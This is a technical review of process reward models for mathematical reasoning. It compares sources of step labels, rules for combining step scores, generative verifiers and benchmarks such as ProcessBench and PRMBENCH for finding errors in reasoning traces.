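A third option is to have a language model read the solution and judge each step directly. The Qwen team at Alibaba compared all three sources of labels after its own rollout-trained PRMs performed poorly (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The team trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first wrong step. The table gives F1 scores, with the four sets of problems in order of difficulty.

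| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

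Human labels gave the best average score and required the fewest solutions for training. They came only from MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on them also did best on the two harder sets. Rollout labels were best on grade-school problems and very poor on olympiad ones. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the Qwen rollouts found the first error in 12.1% of faulty solutions and recognised only 54.4% of error-free ones as correct. This would be expected if the completer often failed to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard problems, and so labelled those steps as wrong.

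The rollout labels and the judge's labels can be compared directly because they cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, many of which OpenAI selected for being convincing but wrong. Some of the human labels' ten-point lead over the judge's may come from this selection rather than from the annotators' accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of rollouts to their labels, which train a PRM to predict whether the solution will succeed, as a value model does, rather than to determine whether the current step is correct. The difference is clearest on solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. On these, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error 3.8% of the time, averaged over the four sets, and one trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time.

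The ranking reversed when the same PRMs picked the best of eight solutions and were scored on the final answer. The PRM trained on Qwen rollouts averaged 65.9%, the one trained on judge labels 65.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%, all slightly below majority voting at 66.2%. The differences are small, but a developer who used only this test would have chosen the labels that produced the PRM worst at locating errors on hard problems.

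To fix this, the team combined rollouts with the judge in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived, and a PRM trained on them matched the one trained on all of the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels had performed alike on the noisy data, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. The best rule was the most lenient one, which marks a step wrong only if all eight rollouts fail. Stricter thresholds would catch more of the false steps that a completer repairs, but they would also reject more true steps on hard problems, which evidently does more harm.

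The team's final seven-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 61.2 of the much larger model used as the judge. It found the error in 53.9% of the solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. The filter alone can't explain these results, because this PRM was also trained on about 1.5 million filtered solutions, over four times as many as in the first experiment.

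Consensus filtering leaves the PRM with few training examples of repaired errors, even though these are common in the long traces of reasoning models. When a solution contains an error that the completer usually repairs, rollouts label the step correct and a good judge labels it incorrect. The filter discards the solution because the labels disagree.

### Labels for traces that repair their errors

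*Beyond the First Error* tested existing PRMs on solutions that reached the right answer, either without errors or after the model made an error and corrected it. The Qwen team's PRM judged 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones correctly. The figures were 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd's PRM, and 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, another open model.

The paper therefore replaces the first-error label with two rules for the steps that follow an error. The error propagation rule marks a step as wrong if it builds on the mistake. The error cessation rule marks a step as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. In the earlier example of the miscounted multiples of 5, the total that uses the bad count would be wrong, and the correction and everything after it would be correct. Neither rule clearly covers the true statement about multiples of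 15 in between, which doesn't use or fix the bad count.

Applying these rules takes a capable judge. Human reviewers accepted 96.3% of o1's verdicts and explanations, but only 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The figure for o1 could be somewhat high, because reviewers who read a persuasive explanation first may agree too readily.

A seven-billion-parameter PRM trained on about 1.7 million samples labelled this way had an F1 score of 0.828 on individual steps, compared with 0.768 for the next best. F1 here combines precision, the share of steps marked correct that were correct, with recall, the share of correct steps that the PRM marked correct. The Qwen team's PRM had a recall of 0.972 but a precision of only 0.634, so it marked many wrong steps as correct. The test somewhat favoured the new PRM, because o1 also helped label the test steps and the older PRMs had learned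 a different definition of a wrong step.

Part of the gain comes from using more of each solution. A PRM trained only on the steps up to the first error was worse at choosing among solutions. When the researchers added enough solutions to make up for the missing labels, it did about as well as the full method on MATH problems but still worse on AIME. Using steps after the first mistake makes sense for long traces, where each solution takes a lot of work to produce and read.

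*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* still uses rollouts but corrects their results. A judge checks every continuation that reached the right answer for a later step that explicitly revises the step under test. If there is one, the continuation counts as a failure for the step under test. In the third row of the rollout example, all three successes would become failures, so the false step would get a hard label of 0.

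With a seven-billion-parameter completer and a judge of the same size, this raised the labels' F1 score against PRM800K from 0.521 to 0.685 and their accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the corrected labels averaged 44.3, up from 30.4 with ordinary rollouts. The judge can't help with correct steps from which the completer fails, because a failed continuation is no evidence about the step. For these, the researchers train the PRM in several rounds, replacing a label with the PRM's score when the two differ by more than a set amount. This raised the ProcessBench average to 57.4. The method assumes that strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong rather than the PRM, which is plausible only once most of the labels are right.

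### Labels from planning problems and proof checkers

If the problem is formal enough, a program can label the steps exactly. Pisano and Navigli use planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, moving freight or pushing boxes around a warehouse. They write the puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. A planning program finds the shortest solution from any position, and simple rules use its results to give each proposed action one of five scores.

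| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current position | 0 |
| Possible, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Possible, but the best plan must then return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Valid, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

For example, pushing a box into a corner from which it can never reach its target scores 0.25. The researchers generated 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems this way and translated them into English with templates. The labelling ran on ordinary processors without a language model.

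Adding these steps to Math-Shepherd's data raised the average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.0, although the puzzles contain no conventional mathematics. The benefit was much smaller where the original labels were better. A PRM trained on PRM800K improved from 60.6 to 62.9, and the Qwen team's PRM only from 73.5 to 73.6. The Qwen PRM gained more outside mathematics, in subjects such as biology, medicine and logic, where its average score rose from 28.2 to 31.8. Planning data therefore seems most useful for extending a PRM beyond mathematics or making up for poor labels.

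It doesn't teach a PRM much about long traces, however. The generating program tries good and bad actions at each position but always continues with the best one, so no example contains a mistake that a later step repairs. The template sentences are also stiff, and the researchers recommend mixing them with ordinary solutions. *LeanPRM* (2026) stays closer to mathematics. It takes step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary prose.

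### Learning from answers alone, or from no labels

Jia and colleagues dispense with step labels altogether. They take Math-Shepherd's solutions, delete the step labels and keep only whether each final answer was right. Their PRM estimates, for each point in the solution, the probability p that an error has occurred so far. A weighted sum turns these into a single prediction P that the answer is wrong:

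P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_T p_T

w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p₁/α) + … + e^(p_T/α))

The weights favour the points where the PRM is most confident of an error, so a solution is judged mainly by its weakest step. A smaller constant α strengthens this effect. For three points with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the last point gets 95% of the weight when α is 0.2, making P about 0.87, but only 51% when α is 1, making P about 0.54. Training adjusts the PRM so that P matches the actual outcome, which also improves the scores for individual points.

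Setting P equal to the largest probability would be simpler, but this failed in preliminary experiments. The PRM in effect became an ORM, because it could predict the outcome from the final point alone, which covers the whole solution, and give meaningless scores to all the other points. Spreading some of the weight over every point prevents this.

The method averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a PRM trained on the same data and base model with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The rollout labels therefore produced worse step scores than final answers alone, despite the compute they require. The researchers chose α using one of the four ProcessBench sets, which may have helped slightly but can't explain such a large lead.

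A PRM trained on human step labels still performs better. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues reduced PRM800K's step labels to one label per solution, and their method came close to a PRM trained on every step label. Those solution labels came from people who had checked the steps, so a flawed solution wasn't marked as sound just because its answer was right. The PRM's advantage may therefore be due more to flawed solutions with right answers than to the missing step labels.

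*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* removes the answer key as well, and relies on what a language model already knows about sound reasoning. The method inserts a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. It then measures how probable the language model finds those signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.4 after the second and 0.7 after the third. The candidates then score as follows:

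- first error at step 1: 0.1
- first error at step 2: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- first error at step 3: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108
- no error: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252

Step 2 is the most plausible first error. In practice, the method adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking. It also scores several solutions together, so that the marked solutions earlier in the batch serve as examples for the later ones. As a side effect, the model gave very high scores whenever all the solutions in a batch had the same error position, and the researchers had to correct for this. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM to predict the positions that score highest.

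The process reward model was trained on PRM800K's solutions without their human labels. On ProcessBench, it was up to 15 percentage points better than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a version that used the human labels, so avoiding annotation required little extra computation.

The PRM's signal comes entirely from the language model, so nothing outside the model corrects errors that it consistently accepts. Scoring solutions together can make the model's judgements more consistent, but it can't add mathematical knowledge that the model lacks. Researchers still need solutions in which someone has independently marked the errors to measure how often this matters.

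## Models that score steps and how their scores are used to choose answers

Developers mostly use a process reward model (PRM) to choose among several solutions to the same question, or to steer a model while it writes one. An outcome reward model (ORM) or a plain majority vote can often choose among solutions too, so a PRM has to choose well enough to justify the cost of its labels.

### How a scoring PRM works

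A scoring process reward model (PRM), which researchers call discriminative, is a language model that outputs a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step instead of probabilities for the next token. The number is the estimated probability that the latest step is correct, based on the question and the steps so far. The model can score every step of a solution in one pass.

Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

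loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the PRM's score for a step, and z is 1 if the label says the step is correct and 0 if not. A correct step scored at 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11, but one scored at 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most loss. Developers usually average the loss over the steps up to and including the first incorrect one. If a solution's first three steps are labeled correct, correct and incorrect, and the PRM scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, which average 0.23. An ORM can use the same formula with one label for the whole solution.

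The loss is lowest when p equals the share of similar steps that have a positive label. The score therefore estimates correctness if the labels come from humans, or the chance of eventual success if they are soft rollout labels. Because training uses each solution only up to its first error, the PRM gets no examples of a model correcting itself.

### Turning step scores into one score

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of a solution at 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. The minimum is 0.4, the product about 0.29 and the mean 0.82. The table compares this solution with three other made-up ones.

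| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps: 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 5 steps: 0.98, except 0.6 at the third | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 40 steps, all 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 steps: 0.98, except 0.05 at the third | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the step scores gives longer solutions lower totals. The forty-step solution ranks below a five-step solution that has a doubtful step, even though none of its own steps is doubtful. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right, and a longer solution does have more places to go wrong. But multiplying also compounds small errors in the scores. If the true probability per step were 0.995 instead of 0.98, the forty-step solution would have an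 82% chance of being right, not 45%.

The mean has the opposite weakness, since it gives 0.97 to a solution that almost certainly contains an error. The minimum avoids both problems but depends on a single score, and a long trace gives the PRM more chances to score a sound step too low. If a model makes an error and then corrects it, the minimum and the product both stay low.

Lightman and colleagues used the product for OpenAI's PRM. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared all four rules and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. It grouped solutions by length, and seven of the eight groups covered 13 steps or fewer, so the choice of rule may matter more for the longer traces of reasoning models.

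### Best-of-N selection and guided search

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A weighted vote adds the scores of all the solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose one solution gives the answer 12 and scores 0.9, while three others give 15 and score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Best-of-N selection returns 12, but the weighted vote returns 15, by 1.2 to 0.9. Neither method can return the right answer if none of the N solutions contains it.

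Guided search uses the scores before a solution is finished. In beam search, a common version, the program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions and has the model propose several next steps for each. It scores all the proposals and continues from the best ones. With four partial solutions and four proposals for each, it scores sixteen steps and keeps four.

The search can drop a bad step before the model builds on it. It needs scores for unfinished solutions, which a PRM is trained to give and an ORM usually isn't. However, a scoring mistake can do more damage here. If the PRM gives a low score to a sound but unusual step, the search permanently discards that line of reasoning.

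### Verifiers that reason before they judge

A scoring PRM does about the same amount of computation per token whether a step is easy or hard to check, and it gives no reasons. A generative PRM writes out a check of the solution before it gives a verdict, an order that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes as "think" and then "judge". To get a score, the developer compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible verdicts:

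score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Some models that write their verdicts in words don't write out their reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one PRM that only labels each step as correct or incorrect and another that writes an explanation before each verdict.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) began by prompting existing reasoning models to check solutions. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift the F1 score by three or four points. Some models tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed to give a usable verdict more than half the time.

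A little training fixed most of this. The researchers had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 in which every verdict matched the human label. These checks used about 8,000 labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 they used to train a scoring PRM for comparison. Training the 14-billion-parameter version of the new verifier, ThinkPRM, took 1.5 hours on one A100 processor.

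ThinkPRM matched or beat the scoring PRM at choosing answers to MATH problems, regardless of the number of samples. In beam search with 1.5-billion-parameter versions of both, it led by about five percentage points. Although both models were trained only on mathematics, ThinkPRM also led by 8 points on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5 on programming problems. The tests were small, with 100 MATH problems and 86 physics questions, so the 8-point lead amounts to about seven questions.

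Both PRMs started from the same reasoning model, so the comparison suggests that writing out a check makes better use of the model's existing knowledge. The quality of the few labels still mattered. When the researchers kept checks whose final verdict matched whether the final answer was correct, ignoring the verdicts on earlier steps, they had almost twice as much training data but got a much worse verifier.

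ThinkPRM has two weaknesses that matter for long traces. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to rank solutions that all look good. Once it labels one step wrong, it also becomes more likely to label later steps wrong, so it may penalise a model for correcting itself.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added running code to the way a verifier checks steps. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and a short Python script, then reads the script's output before giving a verdict. If a step claims that 17 × 24 is 418, for example, the script can print the correct product, 408.

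The seven-billion-parameter GenPRM averaged 75.2 on ProcessBench. Averaging eight checks of each step raised this to 80.5. A PRM trained on the same data to answer yes or no without reasoning scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With eight checks, a version trained only to write analyses reached 78.8, while one trained only to write and run code reached 69.6. This makes sense because a script can confirm a calculation but is less useful for deciding whether it was the right one.

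GenPRM was trained on only 23,000 examples, but producing them took a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and ran between 32 and 128 continuations from each step they labelled. They then had QwQ-32B write checks and discarded about half of the data because the labels disagreed. They also changed the rollout label so that a step counts as correct only if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. A step that cuts the rate from 0.5 to 0.3 fails under this rule but passes under the usual hard label. This change raised the single-check score from 73.2 to 75.2.

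A written check can also help a model revise its solution. Zhao and colleagues gave GenPRM's comments to two general-purpose models over three rounds of revision, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the models commented on their own work instead, accuracy rose only to 46.1%.

### Scoring a raw trace and a clean answer together

ThinkPRM and GenPRM learned to check orderly solutions, not the raw trace that a reasoning model writes before its clean answer. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing PRMs could judge these traces. It applied the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM to traces that R1 and a Gemini model had written for the same 1,000 problems. The two models' scores largely overlapped on the traces but differed more clearly on the clean answers. The overlap doesn't prove on its own that the PRM failed,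 because the traces might have been about equally good.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers used each PRM to choose 1,000 training examples from 59,000 Gemini traces, then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on each selection and measured its accuracy.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM (7B), scoring traces | 13.3% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
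| Qwen PRM (72B), scoring traces | 33.3% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen PRM (72B), scoring clean answers | 36.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| Human selection | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM (7B) | 40.0% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

Math-Shepherd's PRM did no better than random selection. The Qwen PRM did much better, and slightly better again when it scored only the clean answer, without the trace, though on AIME that last difference was one problem out of 30. Zou and colleagues attribute the PRMs' weakness to a mismatch between raw traces and the training data. Raw traces branch, return to earlier steps and revise assumptions, and their steps connect less closely, while the PRMs were trained on polished solutions that rarely have these features.

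ReasonFlux-PRM, the researchers' own model, scores each step and the trace as a whole, then combines the two:

total score = mean step score + α × whole-trace score

In training, the target for each step score combines how similar the step is to the matching part of the clean answer, how sound GPT-4o judges it to be, and how well it follows from the previous step. For the whole-trace target, GPT-4o extracts the general strategy from the output, and another model attempts the problem several times with it. The target is the share of attempts that succeed. The total is the average step score plus the whole-trace score multiplied by α, so if the steps average 0.6, the whole-trace score is 0.75 and α is 1, the total is 1.35. On MATH-500, accuracy was 84.8% with α at 1 and 81.2% with α at 0.1, so the whole-trace score evidently adds information that the step scores miss.

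The total score measures how useful a trace is, so a trace can score high even if some of its steps are false. The step target gives the most weight to whichever of the three measures is highest. If a false step gets 0.9 for similarity, 0.2 for soundness and 0.8 for continuity, its combined score is about 0.72, higher than the plain average of 0.63. The method also assumes that the trace and the answer have the same number of steps, which is rarely true of a raw trace. Because the PRM uses the clean answer to score each step, it is better suited to ranking finished outputs than to guiding a search. In best-of-N selection, it beat the Qwen PRM and majority voting on all four benchmarks tested.

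### A comparison across fourteen subjects

Most of these results come from mathematics. Lee and colleagues covered a wider range of subjects, comparing scoring and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs. They built all four verifiers on the same base model and trained them on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. The training set had 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps because expert annotation in so many subjects would have been expensive. For mathematics, the researchers trained separate versions on the human labels in PRM800K.

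| Questions | Result in best-of-N selection |
|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics | Scoring PRM beat scoring ORM; generative ORM slightly ahead of generative PRM and best overall |
| 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Generative ORM clearly best; the two scoring models level; generative PRM behind |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | Generative ORM best |
| Medicine and law | Both generative models well ahead of the scoring models; generative ORM ahead of or level with generative PRM |

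On MMLU-Pro, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered 50.3% of questions correctly with one attempt and 57.2% with a majority vote over 16. Choosing from the same 16 solutions, the scoring ORM reached 65.4%, the scoring PRM 65.6%, the generative PRM 64.3% and the generative ORM 70.0%. At least one of the 16 was correct for 86.1% of questions, so even the best verifier missed many right answers. Whether PRMs choose better than ORMs among finished solutions, as Liu, Xu and colleagues concluded, therefore seems to depend on the subject and the labels.

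Part of the explanation is that PRMs handle corrected errors badly. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. On these, both kinds of PRM were worse than the ORMs at predicting that the answer was right, and the larger PRMs did worse than the smaller ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that larger models more thoroughly learn the rule that nothing after an error can be correct. When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' accuracy fell sharply, so the ORMs weren't just recognising answers.

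Lee and colleagues also argue that a PRM's errors accumulate with length. If the solution's score is the product of the step scores, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the errors in the terms add up. When those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, then for T steps:

standard deviation of the total error = 0.1 × √T

This is 0.2 for four steps and 1.0 for a hundred, and 1.0 is enough to make the final score wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The paper's proof allows errors in nearby steps to partly cancel, but the total still grows. The researchers also prove that an ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length, but they assume that its variance has such a limit, which is most of the conclusion. The experimental evidence is mixed. Across subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller where solutions were longer, with a correlation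 of −0.61, but the correlation for the scoring PRM was only −0.06.

The generative PRM's training data may also have hurt its performance. Lee and colleagues kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the labels at every step up to the first error, and checks of long solutions failed this test more often. The filter left 94,156 checks, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM, and their lengths matched those of the test solutions less well. Relabelling the steps and loosening the filter didn't improve the PRM, but neither change did much to correct the length mismatch, so it remains unclear how much the mismatch mattered.

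The generative ORM is instructed to verify the solution step by step, and it writes out that check before giving a verdict, so its success doesn't show that steps can go unchecked. Because it has no separate label for each step, it can accept an answer after finding an error that the model later corrected. The test measured only how often each verifier chose a right answer, and an ORM learns to predict whether answers are right. The test didn't measure whether a verifier could locate the error in a faulty solution.

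### Rejecting a bad step before it is committed

Best-of-N selection generates N whole solutions. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, try to use the extra computation only where a solution is going wrong. The model writes one step of at most 2,048 tokens. The same model, with a small set of added parameters switched on, then scores the step. If the score is too low, the program deletes the step and the model tries again from the same point. The program allows up to eight attempts at each point and at most twelve deleted steps per trace.

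To train the scorer, the researchers needed to know which steps reduce the chance of a right answer. Rollouts were too noisy to show the effect of most single steps. In one trace, the chance of success fell by about five percentage points per step on average, and they calculate that reliably detecting a change that small would take about 1,600 rollouts from before the step and 1,600 from after it. The total decline in that trace, from 89% at the start to 19%, was much easier to detect. They therefore label the step at which the chance of success has clearly fallen by a set fraction of its starting value. With a fraction of 30%, the limit in this trace is 62%. Steps clearly above the limit count as acceptable, the step that crosses it counts as bad, and training ignores everything after that.

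A verifier also has to compare different versions of the same step. It can look accurate overall just by telling easy problems from hard ones, but this doesn't help it choose between two continuations of the same solution. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained their verifier on pairs of steps that start from the same point, then refined it with a reward for correct final answers.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. The last column compares the number of tokens generated with the number needed to write one solution.

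| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 54.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% | 1 |
| Majority vote over 8 | 62.4% | 30.2% | 70.6% | 7.3–8.1 |
| ORM chooses from 8 | 61.3% | 32.5% | 67.7% | 7.3–8.1 |
| PRM chooses from 8 | 54.6% | 24.2% | 58.1% | 7.3–8.1 |
| Random step rejection | 54.5% | 20.9% | 60.3% | 1.1–1.3 |
| Step rejection with a separate verifier | 56.2% | 24.8% | 56.3% | 1.1 |
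| Step rejection by the same model | 64.6% | 30.5% | 66.8% | 1.2–1.4 |

Having the same model reject steps raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points and used at most 40% more tokens. Majority voting was better for gpt-oss-20b but needed almost six times as many tokens. Rejecting steps at random did much worse, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. Labelling every step below the limit as bad, instead of only the step that crossed it, lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy to 57.1%. Many of those later steps contained no new error and only followed a bad step.

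The token counts exclude the computation used to score each step and to run the rollouts behind the training labels, and each model needs its own scorer. Like a PRM trained on rollout labels, the scorer may also accept a false step that the model usually corrects later. The comparison with PRMs is also not entirely fair, because the PRM that chose from eight solutions came from the Qwen team's work on short mathematical solutions, while these models write long traces.

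### When step scoring is worth the cost

In Lee and colleagues' tests, scoring PRMs and scoring ORMs both took about 0.0005 seconds per solution, so almost all the extra work a PRM requires is in labeling the steps. Those labels improved answer selection for short mathematical solutions with reliable human annotation. On MMLU-Pro, where a language model supplied the labels, the PRM chose answers no better than an ORM that needed only an answer key.

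Generative verifiers take much longer to run. With ten checks per solution, the generative PRM took 0.031 seconds and the generative ORM 0.057, about 60 and 115 times as long as the scoring models. The PRM was faster because it stops at the first error, so it can also miss a later correction. A developer could instead use the same computation to generate more solutions and take a majority vote. In the 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on problems from the AMC, a high-school mathematics contest. Majority voting was more accurate when few tokens were available, and GenPRM was more accurate when there were many. This is plausible because extra votes stop helping once the most common answer is clear, even if it is wrong, while a verifier can still pick out a less common right answer.

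For a question with a short answer, a majority vote is the sensible starting point, and an ORM is the next thing to try if the vote is often wrong. For long traces and mixed subjects, the evidence favours a generative ORM if the developer has enough compute to run it. A PRM is a better choice for short solutions when good step labels already exist. Step scores are also worth using when a program has to act before the solution is finished, as in guided search, or when someone needs to find the error. A developer who wants to reject steps in long traces should probably train the scorer on the model that writes them, since the separate verifier in Xiong and colleagues' test gained 1.7 points with one model and lost slightly with the other two.

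## How reliably checkers find errors in long reasoning

A PRM can be good at choosing right answers and still be poor at finding errors. Researchers therefore test checkers directly by having people mark the wrong steps in a set of solutions, then comparing the checker's marks with the human ones. The checker may be a PRM or a critic model, which is a general language model prompted to point out the errors in a solution.

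### How a checker is scored

In some tests, a checker only has to find the first error, while in others it has to judge every step. Suppose people have marked steps 4 and 7 of a ten-step solution as wrong, and a checker flags steps 4 and 9. On a first-error test, the checker gets full marks because it found step 4, and its false alarm at step 9 doesn't count.

A test of every step can combine precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong steps that the checker flagged. Both are 50% here, and so is their harmonic mean, the usual F1 score. Another formula, balanced F1, combines accuracy on correct steps with accuracy on wrong ones. The checker passed seven of the eight correct steps and flagged one of the two wrong ones:

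balanced F1 = (2 × 0.875 × 0.5) / (0.875 + 0.5) = 0.64

The same output therefore scores 100%, 50% or 64% depending on the formula, so F1 scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. The formulas all penalise a checker that passes everything. Such a checker would judge 80% of the steps in this example correctly, but its balanced F1 would be 0.

### Finding the first error

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, an early test made up of 2,186 short traces by Google's PaLM 2 on simple tasks such as sorting words and following a series of swaps. The checker had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, answered correctly for 52.9% of the traces. Models were much better at correcting an error once the researchers told them where it was.

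*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same task on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models wrote the solutions, which average between five and nine steps. Its F1 score is balanced and calculated over whole solutions, and a faulty solution counts as correctly judged only if the checker identifies the exact first error.

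| Checker | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM (7B) | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM (7B) | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Critic | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
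| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Large critic models found errors more reliably than the process reward models (PRMs) available at the time, and reasoning models were the best critics. Every checker did worse on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH than on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, but o1-mini's score fell by only 11 points, while that of Skywork's PRM fell by 50.

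Errors are hard to find partly because a right answer is weaker evidence of a sound solution on harder problems. Annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions from GSM8K, 18.8% of those from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. A checker can tell whether a grade-school solution is sound largely by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. A checker that did this on Omni-MATH would wrongly pass more than half of the solutions with right answers.

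### Which kinds of error checkers miss

A single score doesn't show what a checker overlooks. To build *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert specified kinds of errors into correct solutions from OpenAI's PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, and solutions average 13.4 steps. Its PRMScore is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. Random guessing scores 50. The researchers chose the weights to separate the models as clearly as possible, so the gaps may look larger than under another weighting.

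| Inserted error | Average of 14 open PRMs | Average of 4 commercial critics | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Statement contrary to known facts | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
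| False statement made with great confidence | 64.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |

A ninth category contains correct alternative solutions with no inserted error, and nearly every checker scored above 90 on it. o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model tied for the highest overall score, 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 cases. The best process reward model, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, scored 68.2.

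The PRMs' low score for redundant steps is less worrying than it looks, because a redundant step is usually true and most PRMs learn to judge whether steps are correct, not whether a solution needs them. Missing conditions matter more, since an argument that omits a necessary case can be invalid even when every sentence in it is true. They were the hardest category for the commercial critics. A checker can often detect a false statement by reading the step alone, but to catch a missing condition it has to work out what should be there.

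Many process reward models (PRMs) also marked nearly every step as correct. ReasonEval-7B identified 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, identifying 82.9% of correct steps and 58.2% of wrong ones.

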